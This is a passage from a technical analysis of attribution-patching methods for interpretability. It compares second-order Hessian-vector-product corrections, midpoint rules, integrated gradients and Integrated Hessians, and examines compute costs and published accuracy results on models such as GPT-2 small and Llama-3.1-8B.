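Smoothing around the clean run can reveal an interaction without giving its size. The earlier function max(0, t_1 + t_2 − 1) has an interaction of 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each gate, the smoothed cross-term at the clean run is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, because almost no samples reach the kink. Even the best noise width gives only 0.24. For each gate, half of the samples also move away from the contrasting activation, into a region the patch never reaches.

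Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem, because many of their encoders end in a ReLU or a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Zhang and Wang call the encoder an additional source of curvature and leave measuring its size to future work. A Hessian-vector product cannot measure it, since that method treats the encoder's second derivatives as zero.

If all the patched features belong to one layer, the encoder comes before the patch and everything after the patch is the original transformer, so the encoder's kinks don't affect the estimate. Zhang and Wang's test on features in GPT-2 small appears to be this kind, with separate results for two layers. The kinks matter when the experimenter inserts autoencoders at several layers, because patches to earlier features then pass through later encoders.

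Suppose a later feature has an encoder input of −1 on the clean prompt, and patching either of two earlier features raises that input by 0.6. Either patch alone brings the input to −0.4, which leaves the later feature off, but both together bring it to 0.2, which turns the feature on. The interaction in the feature's activation is 0.2, but every derivative of that activation at the clean run is zero.

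A top-k encoder is even harder to handle, because a feature's activation jumps to zero when another feature displaces it from the top k. The result for SmoothHess assumes that the function has no jumps, and gradients taken on either side of a jump give no information about it. Methods that compare values of the metric, including exact patching of pairs, don't have this weakness.

### Curvature at the midpoint

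The interaction is the average of the mixed derivative over the unit square, so a better estimate should sample the square more fairly than its clean corner does. The simplest choice is the centre:

I_ij ≈ ∂_i∂_jF(½, ½),

with both gates half open and all the others closed. If the mixed derivative changes linearly across the square, its value at the centre is exactly the average. The leading error therefore comes from its curvature:

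I_ij − ∂_i∂_jF(½, ½) ≈ (1/24)(F_iiij + F_ijjj),

where the fourth derivatives are also taken at the centre. The average squared distance from the centre along each side is 1/12, and the Taylor expansion supplies another factor of ½. Halving both patches divides this error by about 16, compared with about 8 for the cross-term at the clean run.

For the original tanh patches, the interaction is −0.0846. The midpoint estimate is −0.0866, only slightly closer than the clean-run estimate of −0.0872. With patches half that size, the midpoint estimate has an error of 1.0%, compared with 4.6% for the clean-run estimate.

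For the patches of 3 and 4, the midpoint estimate is −0.032, while the actual interaction is −0.536. The estimate misses nearly all the curvature because the centre of the square is already in the flat region. A higher-order error doesn't guarantee a better estimate once the patches are large. Dividing the square into four equal cells and averaging the estimates from their midpoints gives −0.273, and using 16 cells gives −0.477. With K cells along each side, the error eventually shrinks as 1/K².

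Each pair has its own midpoint, so the midpoint rule needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each pair instead of one for a whole row. This is hard to justify when one forward pass with both components patched gives the interaction exactly, once we know the separate effects. The midpoint is more useful for checking a few cross-terms. If a cross-term changes a lot between the clean run and the midpoint, its clean-run value is not representative.

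### Differences between patched gradients

A cheaper form of averaging handles all the partners of component i together. Run the model with i patched, compute every attribution score again, and subtract the scores from the clean run:

I_ij ≈ g_j(i patched) − g_j(clean) = ∂_jF(1,0) − ∂_jF(0,0).

The estimate is exact in i, because i is fully patched, and first-order in j, because it uses only the slopes with gate j closed. Its leading error is ½F_ijj. The cross-term has this error as well as ½F_iij.

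The method needs no second derivatives, so it can work on ReLU networks. If the later feature's clean encoder input in the autoencoder example is −0.5 instead of −1, patching one earlier feature turns the later feature on and raises the other earlier feature's score from 0 to 0.6. The interaction is 0.5, but the cross-term is still zero. With the original input of −1, patching one earlier feature doesn't cross the ReLU's kink, so the difference of gradients is also zero.

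When i feeds j, the two kinds of patch require different calculations. For shift patches, we multiply the new gradient by the original δ_j. For overwrite patches, we multiply it by j's contrasting activation minus its activation in the run with i patched.

The table compares the estimates on both versions of the tanh example.

| Estimate | Leading error | Patches 0.3 and 0.4 | Patches 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
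| Exact interaction | none | −0.0846 | −0.536 |
| Cross-term at the clean run | ½(F_iij + F_ijj) | −0.0872 | −8.72 |
| Midpoint | (1/24)(F_iiij + F_ijjj) | −0.0866 | −0.032 |
| Average over 16 cells | about 1/16 of the midpoint's | −0.0847 | −0.477 |
| Gradient difference, 1 patched | ½F_122 | −0.0910 | −3.13 |
| Gradient difference, 2 patched | ½F_112 | −0.0899 | −2.36 |

The gradient differences are less accurate than the cross-term for the small patches, where the cross-term's errors happen to cancel. They are much more accurate for the large patches, but still four to six times too large. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the clean run, where component 2 has a score of 3.146 but a true effect of 0.538. After component 1 is patched, component 2's score is 0.015 and its true effect is 0.002.

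Subtracting the measured effect of component 2 in place of its clean score is accurate only if the model responds almost linearly to j once i is patched. This substitution gives −0.523, which is very close to −0.536, but for the small patches it gives −0.031 when the interaction is −0.085. Both scores contain a similar error from component 2's self-curvature, and the ordinary difference cancels most of it, while the substitution leaves it in.

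Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) developed this approach for the inputs of a neural network that takes DNA sequences, in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*. Their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, involves mutating one position in the sequence, recomputing the importance of all the others, and taking the difference. The number of backward passes grows with the number of positions instead of the number of pairs.

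One test of the method used a network trained to recognize sequences that contain two particular short patterns together. Of the four planted patterns, only that pair received high interaction scores. The test shows that the method can find a strong interaction, but it doesn't measure how accurate the scores are.

Greenside and colleagues note that the scores can be asymmetric, meaning that mutating A may change B's importance by a different amount than mutating B changes A's. The exact interaction is symmetric, so if the two estimates differ, as −3.13 and −2.36 do, at least one is wrong. Equal estimates can still be inaccurate, because the two would match whatever their error if both tanh patches had the same size.

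### Multi-step Hessian-vector products

Zhang and Wang's remedy for overshoot divides a patch into K equal steps and makes a second-order estimate at the start of each one. For a single component, let g_i(s) and G_ii(s) be its slope and self-curvature with gate i at s and every other gate closed. The calculation is:

1. Set gate i to 0.
2. Compute g_i(s) and G_ii(s) at the current setting.
3. Add g_i(s)/K + G_ii(s)/(2K²) to the running total.
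4. Open the gate by another 1/K, and repeat until K steps are complete.

The total is

Δ_i ≈ Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} [g_i(k/K)/K + G_ii(k/K)/(2K²)].

With K = 1, this is the ordinary second-order estimate. Zhang and Wang prove that the error is at most

L₃‖δ_i‖³ / (6K²),

where L₃ limits how much the Hessian can change per unit of distance along the patch. The reasoning takes two steps. Over a patch of length d, the Hessian at a fraction t of the way differs from its starting value by at most L₃td. A change in curvature at that point affects the final value with weight 1 − t, so the error is at most L₃d³ times the integral of t(1 − t), which is 1/6. Each of the K steps has length d/K and an error of at most L₃d³/(6K³), and adding K of these errors gives the bound.

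Patching component 1 alone in the large tanh example changes the metric by 0.536, and the first-order estimate is 2.359.

| Steps K | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.912 | −1.448 |
| 2 | 0.315 | −0.221 |
| 5 | 0.499 | −0.037 |
| 10 | 0.526 | −0.010 |

The single correction has the wrong sign, but five steps reduce the error to 7%. Going from five steps to ten divides the error by 3.7, close to the factor of 4 in the bound.

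The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because nobody knows L₃ for a real model. Zhang and Wang estimated it from Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of each patch. Three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest, so the estimate may be too low. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, the failures were concentrated in the first layer.

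The error also shrinks as 1/K² without second derivatives if we compute the slope at the middle of each step instead of the start. The leading constant is then 1/24 instead of 1/6. In the example, ten midpoint slopes give 0.533, compared with 0.499 for five second-order steps, which need the same number of backward passes. In Zhang and Wang's comparisons with equal compute, multi-step correction and averaged gradients mostly tied.

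Multi-step correction adds little for cross-terms. Adding up row i of the Hessian at points along component i's patch would give the total change in every other component's score, but the difference between the gradients at the two ends of the patch already gives that total exactly.

### Moving one component or all of them

Averaging slopes along a patch is the method of integrated gradients. If gate i alone moves from 0 to 1, the average is

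∫₀¹ ∂_iF(0, …, s, …, 0) ds = Δ_i,

by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Isolated integrated gradients therefore converge to the result of patching that component, which is why Zhang and Wang treat them as the limit of accuracy for their own method.

The alternative is to move every component at once. Hanna and colleagues do something close to this in edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which they designed to avoid zero gradients. They blend the embeddings of the clean and contrasting prompts (the vectors that enter the first layer) in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. Scoring all the edges this way takes a few runs, and they use five.

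To see what moving everything together measures, suppose that F is quadratic and open all the gates at the same speed. When they are all at s, the slope in gate i is

g_i + s Σ_j G_ij.

The average value of s is ½, so component i's score is

g_i + ½G_ii + ½ Σ_{j ≠ i} G_ij.

The first two terms are its isolated effect. The rest is half of every cross-term in which it takes part.

This score is also component i's Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among the participants. The Shapley value is the change in the metric when i is patched, averaged over all the orders in which the components can be patched one at a time. Each component j patched before i adds G_ij to that change. Component j comes before i in half of the orders, which gives the same factor of ½.

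Correcting an attribution score with half its row sum also gives the joint score, as in the earlier three-component example. The gap between a component's joint score and its isolated effect can be useful, since it equals half the sum of the component's cross-terms and can be found without second derivatives.

The equality with the Shapley value holds only up to second order. For F(t) = t_1² t_2, moving both gates together gives component 1 a score of ⅔ and component 2 ⅓, but both Shapley values are ½. The match with EAP-IG is even less exact, because blending the embeddings moves later activations along curves instead of straight lines, and a component that feeds another passes part of the change on to it.

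Hanna and colleagues' results fit this account. EAP-IG's edge rankings matched those from exact patching less closely than the ordinary first-order rankings did, but its circuits were more faithful on many tasks, meaning that the model's behaviour changed less when the researchers overwrote everything outside the circuit. That test patches many edges at once, so a score that includes some of the interactions could plausibly do better on it. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

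They also tried averaging only two gradients, one from each prompt. This average is exact for a quadratic metric, because the gradient changes linearly between the two prompts. The two-gradient average did about as well as using five blended inputs on five of their six tasks. This suggests that intermediate points matter little for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, but it is weak evidence that the metric is nearly quadratic, since a circuit can be faithful even if the scores are inaccurate.

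### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in the journal version of *Explaining Explanations*, derive in full, apply joint integrated gradients twice. The first application gives component i's score, and the second divides that score among all the components. In gate notation, the value for two different components is

Γ_ij = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂_i∂_jF(αβ, …, αβ) dα dβ.

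Like the remedies above, this formula averages the mixed derivative over a range of settings. But it samples only the diagonal, where every gate is equally open, and multiplies the derivative by αβ, which averages ¼.

The product f = x_1 x_2, with a baseline of zero, shows the effect of that factor. The first application gives each variable a score of ½x_1x_2. The second divides each score equally between the two variables:

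| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Variable 1** | ¼x_1x_2 | ¼x_1x_2 |
| **Variable 2** | ¼x_1x_2 | ¼x_1x_2 |

The two cross-terms together receive half of the product x_1x_2, and the two self-terms receive the other half. But neither variable has any effect while the other is zero, so the four-run interaction equals the whole product.

Janizek and colleagues require the entries of the table to add up to the total change in the output, so each entry is a share of that change, not an estimate of what a joint patch adds. For a quadratic function, multiplying Γ_ij by 4 recovers the cross-term, but no fixed factor works in general. For t_1² t_2, for example, the interaction is 4.5 times Γ_12.

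Zhang and Wang also compare Integrated Hessians with their correction for single components. They argue that it gives the self-curvature a coefficient of ¼ when an accurate correction needs ½. This is true of the part that contains second derivatives, but Janizek and colleagues' self-term has another part, an average of the slope along the path. For a quadratic function of one gate, the two parts are

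(g_i + ¼G_ii) + ¼G_ii = g_i + ½G_ii,

which is exact. The coefficient falls to ¼ only if the clean-run slope g_i replaces the averaged slope in the first part. Zhang and Wang's comparison is therefore evidence against adding the second-derivative part to an ordinary attribution score, and not against the complete self-term.

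## Time and memory in large models

### Rows and pairs

For the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 Hessian-vector products (HVPs) replace 523,776 joint forward passes per prompt, assuming the experimenter already knows each head's separate effect. For the neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, 14,336 HVPs replace about 103 million joint passes.

These counts overstate the saving, because an HVP takes longer than a forward pass. In Zhang and colleagues' timings for Qwen3-8B on H100 hardware, 1,600 exact single-head patches in batches of 16 took 13.98 seconds, and 400 HVPs run one at a time took 51.77 seconds. At these rates, one HVP takes as long as about 15 exact patches. Patching two heads at once takes one forward pass, as patching one does, so measuring the model's 662,976 pairs of heads on one prompt would take about 1.6 hours, compared with two and a half minutes for the 1,152 HVPs.

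For a small group of components, measuring interactions exactly with joint patches can be faster than estimating them with Hessian-vector products (HVPs). Let r be the number of exact patches that take as long as one HVP. Covering all pairs among m components takes m(m − 1)/2 joint patches or m − 1 HVPs, so HVPs are faster only if m is greater than 2r. With r = 15, the break-even point is 30 components. The 26 heads of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit form 325 pairs. If the same ratio holds for that model, the 25 HVPs needed to cover them would take as long as 375 joint patches. The joint patches would also give the true interactions instead of estimates.

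HVPs save the most time when one row covers many partners. Each head of Qwen3-8B has 1,151 partners, and computing its row takes as long as 15 patches. An experimenter could compute every row and then patch the 1,000 pairs with the largest cross-terms. The patching would add only nine seconds. It would reveal false positives but miss strongly interacting pairs whose cross-terms are close to zero.

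When one HVP per component is too many, a search can use the Hessian rows it has already computed to choose which to compute next. *H-Sets*, a method for image classifiers, starts from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score in a segment of the image. It computes that pixel's row of the Hessian, keeps the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold, and repeats the process from those pixels. On ImageNet, H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per image, depending on the network, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for integrated gradients.

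### What has to stay in memory

Reverse over reverse has to keep the intermediate results of both the forward pass and the first backward pass.

In long prompts, most of this memory goes to attention. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, so a prompt of T tokens gives a T × T matrix. Half of the matrix is zero because heads can't attend to later tokens, but ordinary code stores the zeros too. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and a 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so the attention weights take

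32 × 32 × T² × 4 bytes.

Recording the first backward pass adds at least two matrices of the same size for each head, one each for the gradients at the attention weights and at the scores. The last column of the table shows the memory needed to store one number per MLP neuron at every position.

| Prompt length | Attention weights | With both gradients | One number per MLP neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
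| 14 tokens | 0.8 MiB | 2.3 MiB | 24.5 MiB |
| 1,024 tokens | 4 GiB | 12 GiB | 1.75 GiB |
| 8,192 tokens | 256 GiB | 768 GiB | 14 GiB |

The model's parameters take another 32 GB in 32-bit precision. An L40S GPU has 48 GB of memory and an H100 usually has 80 GB, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens is a tight fit on the L40S, and 8,192 tokens won't fit on either. Memory is not a problem for prompts like the Mary-and-John sentence, which has 14 tokens.

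There are several ways to reduce the total:

- **Freeze the parameters.** If the software doesn't expect to compute gradients for the model's weight matrices, it has no need to store the inputs to each matrix multiplication.
- **Gate only later layers.** Nothing before the first gate depends on the gates, so the software records only the layers after it.
- **Use forward over reverse.** This stores each attention weight and its rate of change, which takes 8 GiB at 1,024 tokens, and does not record the backward pass.
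- **Use activation checkpointing.** This discards most intermediate values during the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them.

Checkpointing saves less memory with reverse over reverse, because the recorded backward pass keeps the recomputed values in memory. In PyTorch, this combination also requires `use_reentrant=False`, because the older version of checkpointing doesn't work with `torch.autograd.grad`. `jax.checkpoint` can be combined with forward over reverse, which avoids both problems.

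### Fused attention kernels

Fused kernels such as FlashAttention never store the T × T attention matrices. Sebastian Raschka explains that FlashAttention builds its output block by block, and its backward pass can recompute each block from a few saved statistics. This saves a lot of memory, but a Hessian-vector product (HVP) also needs a rule for differentiating that backward pass, which many fused kernels lack.

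PyTorch users have run into this missing rule with two kernels. In a forum post titled *RuntimeError*, a user computing HVPs for a GPT model got the error "is not implemented" for the derivative of FlashAttention's backward pass. Another post, *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, describes the same failure with PyTorch's memory-efficient kernel in version 2.1.0, using code that had worked in 1.13.0. Both posts are about older versions, so they don't establish what the current version supports. Running the code is a quick way to check, because an unsupported kernel raises an error instead of returning a wrong number.

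PyTorch users can switch to unfused attention by selecting the math backend with `sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.MATH)`. JAX has a similar option, `implementation="xla"`, in its attention function. Both store the full matrices, so the memory figures in the table apply.

*JVP Flash Attention* (Morehead, 2025) offers a third option, a fused kernel for PyTorch 2.8 or later that supports HVPs. In Morehead's 16-bit benchmark of second-order derivatives at 128 tokens without a mask, the kernel used 4.1 MB and took 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 16.5 MB and 0.61 milliseconds for the math backend. It passed the gradient check with causal masks at 32 and 64 tokens but failed at the same lengths with additive masks, which add a number to each attention score. Some model code supplies its causal mask in additive form, so a few HVPs are worth checking against the math backend first. The benchmark tested version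 0.10.0, and PyPI's *recent updates for jvp-flash-attention* (2026) lists a newer version, 0.14.0, released in March 2026.

The difference between patched gradients, described earlier, avoids the problem because it requires only first derivatives. It therefore works with any fused kernel that supports ordinary backpropagation.

### Low precision

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If the software rounds logits of that size to bfloat16, the four-run formula can't resolve an interaction much smaller than 0.0625. In 32-bit precision, the spacing in the same range is about one millionth.

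Computing a Hessian-vector product (HVP) directly avoids the error from subtracting the outputs of separate runs, although rounding still affects each step of the calculation. Estimating an HVP from two nearby gradients is much less reliable. A bfloat16 gradient of about 1 can be off by 0.004, and dividing by a step of 0.001 turns that into an error of 4. The difference between patched gradients uses the full patch as its step, so it doesn't magnify rounding errors this way.

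Rounding can affect results for single neurons even at 32-bit precision. Zhang and colleagues turned off TF32, a GPU mode that speeds up 32-bit matrix multiplication by rounding its inputs, and recalculated the exact effects with only the model's final readout in 64-bit precision. Their correction method's advantage over a baseline fell from 17.4% to 10.1% on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B, and from 10.9% to 4.1% on subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-14B. Many interactions between neurons are probably smaller than the neurons' separate effects, so rounding could affect them even more.

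### Measured times

Zhang and Wang measured the time per prompt for all components together on an L40S.

| Model | Attribution patching | With HVP correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.4 s | 1.1 s | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.8 s | 2.2 s | 2.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.1 s | 8.9 s | 2.9 |

Given these ratios, the measured times probably describe a single joint product, which gives row sums. If each of Pythia-410M's 384 heads needed its own second backward pass of 1.4 seconds, the correction would take about nine minutes.

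The timings for edges are harder to interpret. For GPT-2 small, first-order scores took 1.6 seconds, the one-step correction took 5.8 seconds, and the five-step correction took 4.5 seconds. Five steps should take longer than one, so something other than the number of passes, such as start-up time, must have affected the results.

Zhang and colleagues compare the methods more clearly on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, also on an L40S, using 30 sets of prompts per task and three layers. The derivative methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest attribution scores, while exact patching covered all 14,336. The table gives seconds per layer.

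| Method | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| HVP, 256 neurons | 18.69 | 18.70 | 18.76 |
| Four-step HVP, 256 neurons | 131.52 | 131.57 | 132.01 |
| Five-step HVP, 256 neurons | 169.23 | 169.15 | 169.68 |
| Isolated integrated gradients, 4 points, 256 neurons | 73.76 | 73.31 | 73.33 |
| Isolated integrated gradients, 8 points, 256 neurons | 147.10 | 146.56 | 146.10 |
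| Exact patching, all 14,336 neurons | 125.24 | 53.43 | 69.23 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring every neuron in the layer exactly, and more than three times as long on factual completion. Even four-point integrated gradients took longer than exact patching on two of the three tasks. For single effects, these corrections had no advantage in time or accuracy over exact measurement.

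Computing a layer's cross-terms with HVPs would be much faster than patching every pair of neurons. Each HVP took about 0.073 seconds, so computing a row for every neuron in the layer would take about 17 minutes per prompt. Patching all 103 million pairs would take 4 to 10 days, depending on the task. For all 42 layers, the HVPs would take at least 12 hours per prompt, and the full matrix would take up about 1.4 terabytes.

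In this comparison, one HVP took as long as 8 to 20 exact patches, so the break-even point would be between about 17 and 39 neurons. The ratio varies because the time for exact patching changed with the task, while the time for HVPs hardly changed. That suggests the HVPs ran one at a time and spent much of their time on fixed overheads, such as reading the model's parameters from memory.

Batching should reduce those overheads. We can put 64 copies of a prompt in one batch, give each copy its own gates, and differentiate the attribution score of a different component in each copy. A single run of the second backward pass then returns 64 rows. PyTorch can also compute several rows from one saved record with the option `is_grads_batched=True`. Counting only arithmetic, an extra row should take only as much work as a few forward passes, so batching could bring the break-even point well below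 30 components.

Zhang and Wang propose saving time by correcting only components with a high reliability score, defined as half the size of the self-curvature divided by the size of the attribution score. Computing this score takes the same HVP as the correction, so by the time we can flag a component, we already have its one-step correction. The score can save time only by showing which components need further steps. Zhang and Wang estimate that selective correction of GPT-2 small's edges would take about 1.9 seconds instead of 5.8, but they count HVPs only for the flagged edges and leave out the time needed to find them.

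### The 25-day estimate

Zhang and Wang describe isolated integrated gradients as infeasible for models with 8 billion or more parameters, estimating that the method would take about 25 GPU-days per task. However, they report results for five-step HVP correction on these models. By their count, five-step correction requires ten backward passes per head, the same as ten-point integrated gradients, or 10,240 per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B.

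Zhang and Wang attribute the difference to batching. They write in their appendix that the HVP calculation handles all components at once and needs only two backward passes per prompt. But at the clean run, as explained earlier, a joint product gives row sums instead of self-curvatures. At later steps, the batched calculation also has to move all the heads along their patches together, so it no longer follows the path of a single head. Integrated gradients can also move all the heads together with equally few backward passes, but Zhang and Wang reject that version because it measures "a fundamentally different quantity". Both methods need about 10,000 backward passes per prompt if each head moves alone, and about ten if all the heads move together.

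HVP correction saves a little computation because all the heads start from the same clean run and can share the first gradient. At each later step, every head is at a different point on its own path and needs a new gradient as well as an HVP. With K steps, this comes to 2K − 1 backward passes per head, plus the shared one. The Gemma timings fit this count closely. After subtracting the time for attribution patching, each pass takes 18.3 to 18.8 seconds per 256 neurons for every derivative method in the table. For Llama-3.1-8B, five steps would take 9,217 backward passes per prompt, only 10% fewer than ten-point integrated gradients.

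The estimate of 25 days also looks too high. Zhang and Wang report that one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models. They count it as two passes per head, so ten passes should take five times as long, or between half a day and six days. For a task with 50 prompts, 25 days would mean 4.2 seconds per pass. If each pass took 0.13 seconds, as the HVPs did on Qwen3-8B, the same work would take about 18 hours, although the 0.13-second figure comes from a faster GPU.

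The reported run times also suggest that Zhang and Wang computed a separate HVP for each head in these larger models. If the 2.4-hour run covered 50 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, it took 0.17 seconds per head per prompt, which is plausible for one HVP. If they had instead computed a single joint product for each prompt, each product would have taken almost three minutes, while the whole calculation on Pythia-2.8B took 8.9 seconds.

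Isolated integrated gradients and multi-step correction both approximate the effect of patching one head, which a single forward pass measures exactly. Patching every head in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, about a tenth as many as either method needs, and no backward passes. Zhang and Wang must have run exact patching on the larger models too, because they calculated each method's error by comparing its estimates with the exact effects.

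## Tests of the second-order correction on single components

Most direct tests of second-order correction patch one component at a time, so they measure self-curvature but not cross-terms. They are still relevant to cross-terms because they show whether derivatives taken at the clean run describe the metric after a patch of realistic size. If a component's own curvature changes greatly along its patch, there is little reason to expect its mixed derivatives to stay constant.

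### The five largest effects

Zhang and Wang tested seven models on three tasks. The models came from five families and ranged in size from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B. In the indirect-object task, they made the contrasting prompt by swapping a name, as in the Mary-and-John example. In the greater-than task, the model reads that a war lasted from, say, 1732 to "17" and should complete the second date with a later year. In factual completion, the model predicts the next word of a factual statement. For these last two tasks, they made the contrasting prompt by replacing one early token with a random token from the vocabulary. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token.

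The main measure, top-5 relative error, uses only the five heads with the largest exact patching effects. It is the mean absolute error of those five estimates divided by the range of the exact effects. An error of 20% means that these estimates are off, on average, by a fifth of the difference between the highest and lowest exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP | Five-step HVP |
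|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

In the first two rows, one correction removes between a third and slightly over half of the error, and five shorter steps remove over 80%, as we would expect from a Taylor expansion of a smooth function over a moderately large patch. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error, as in the large tanh example.

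One HVP lowered the top-5 error in the other 13 of the 14 model-task pairs. The reduction depended mainly on the task, ranging from 34% to 62% on the indirect-object task, excluding Pythia-410M, but only from 4% to 17% on factual completion.

The largest reported gain, from 7.41% to 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, is hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang omit the multi-step result because Gemma's tokenizer splits two-digit numbers, which makes the task unusable, but the same problem applies to the two figures they do report.

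### Typical components

The same paper gives much larger gains for components in general. These figures are medians over all components and prompts, with ranges across models.

| Component | Attribution patching | One HVP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% | 72–90% |
| Neuron inputs | 32.8–35.4% | 11.7–15.6% | 56–67% |
| Residual stream | 42.1–45.4% | 13.6–14.2% | 66–70% |
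| MLP layer output (Qwen2.5-1.5B only) | 45.6% | 15.7% | 68% |
| Neuron outputs | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% | 2–7% |

The main text describes the gains for heads and neurons as reductions in top-5 error, but an appendix shows that they are reductions in median error. For the heads of Pythia-410M on factual prompts, one HVP lowered the median error from 4.1% to 1.1%, but the top-5 error only from 68.65% to 65.58%. Both results appear to come from the same 55 prompts, judging by the number of records. The correction therefore works very well for a typical head, but much less well for the few heads that an experimenter most wants to measure.

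Tests with other contrasting inputs have the same limitation. Zhang and Wang tried random tokens, activations from unrelated prompts, and activations set to zero. One HVP reduced the median error by roughly 79% to 90% in most models. For Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, where one HVP more than doubled the top-5 error under the usual name swap, it still reduced the median error by 36% to 50% with these inputs. When they swapped whole entities, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the reduction was 54% for GPT-2 small and 59% for Pythia-410M.

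The tests also included patching about 2,500 sparse-autoencoder features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small. The correction reduced the mean absolute error by 82% at one layer and 86% at the other. But the first-order estimates already correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher, so the correction would hardly change the ranking of the features.

Oddly, the correction removes almost none of the first-order error for neuron outputs. Zhang and Wang attribute the small gain to the model responding almost linearly to these patches, but that would explain only why the first-order error is small. When a smooth function is nearly linear, the second-order term normally accounts for most of the remaining error. Heads have a similar first-order error, and the correction removes at least three quarters of it. One possible explanation is rounding in the exact measurement, which could produce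 an error of a few per cent for effects as small as a single neuron's.

### An error that more steps do not remove

With enough points, isolated integrated gradients should reproduce the exact patching effect. The table compares their top-5 error with that of multi-step correction at equal compute.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
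| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.57% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 18.03% | 17.26% |

On factual completion, integrated gradients and multi-step correction end up within half a percentage point of each other but 32% to 64% away from the exact effects. They sample different derivatives along the patch, so their close agreement suggests that both have nearly converged. For Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.26% to 18.47%, and multi-step correction stopped improving at about ten steps. Any remaining error from curvature should keep shrinking as the steps get shorter.

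Zhang and Wang count 18.03% against 18.47% as a win for their method, with less than a third of the computation. Both methods should be approaching zero, so a difference of 0.44 points near 18% is weak evidence of which is more accurate.

Something other than curvature probably accounts for much of the plateau. The estimate and the exact measurement may not describe the same patch. For example, one might cover a head's output at every token position and the other only at the last position. Adding integration points would then give a more accurate estimate for a different patch from the one measured. However, a mismatch this simple should also have kept the error high for GPT-2 small, where it fell to 3%, unless the code differed between tasks.

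A mismatch in averaging would better fit the pattern across tasks. The indirect-object prompts share a template, so a head's effect usually has the same sign on all of them. Factual prompts vary, and a head that raises the metric on one may lower it on another. If the code averaged absolute values for the estimated effects and signed values for the measured effects, or the reverse, even perfect estimates would appear wrong on the factual prompts.

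A few unusual prompts could also dominate the average. A random early token may hardly affect some factual answers, so the error would be divided by a very small range of exact effects. Rounding could then produce a large relative error, especially since Zhang and Wang used mixed precision outside the gradient calculation. The error does seem to vary widely between prompts. On the greater-than task with GPT-2 small, five-step correction had an error of 23.33% and integrated gradients had 32.98%, yet the difference was not statistically significant over 200 prompts.

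We can test for a mismatch without adding integration points. The integration path ends at the patched run, so the change in the metric from the start of the path to its end should equal the saved patching effect. If it doesn't, the two parts of the code apply different patches. If it does, the remaining possible causes are the averaging and an integral that has not converged. Repeating the exact patches in 32-bit precision would test for rounding.

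For now, it is safer to compare the correction with integrated gradients than with the exact effects. In eight of the nine model-task pairs with both results, one HVP gave between 41% and 93% of the improvement from integrated gradients. In the ninth, Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, the correction increased the error. By this measure, a second-order expansion at the clean run corrects much of the removable error for important heads, but seldom nearly all of it.

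### Finding the unreliable estimates

A first-order ranking can miss an important component, such as head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, this head's exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest among the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. Adding half the self-curvature raises the estimate to 0.404, which recovers 39% of the missing effect and moves the head up to 12th.

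The correction also improves the overall ranking. The top 15 heads by attribution score include 14 of the true top 15, and the corrected top 15 include all of them. In the top ten, the number of correct heads rises from eight to nine. Zhang and Wang credit head 11 of layer 4 with improving the overlap at every cutoff, but that head ranks only 12th after the correction, so the gain in the top ten must come from another head.

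Their reliability score, |½G_ii| / |g_i|, is meant to flag such cases before anyone runs an exact patch. Despite the name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. For head 11 of layer 4, the score is 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The actual error is 3.4 times the attribution score, so the flag is correct, but 1.32 understates the error.

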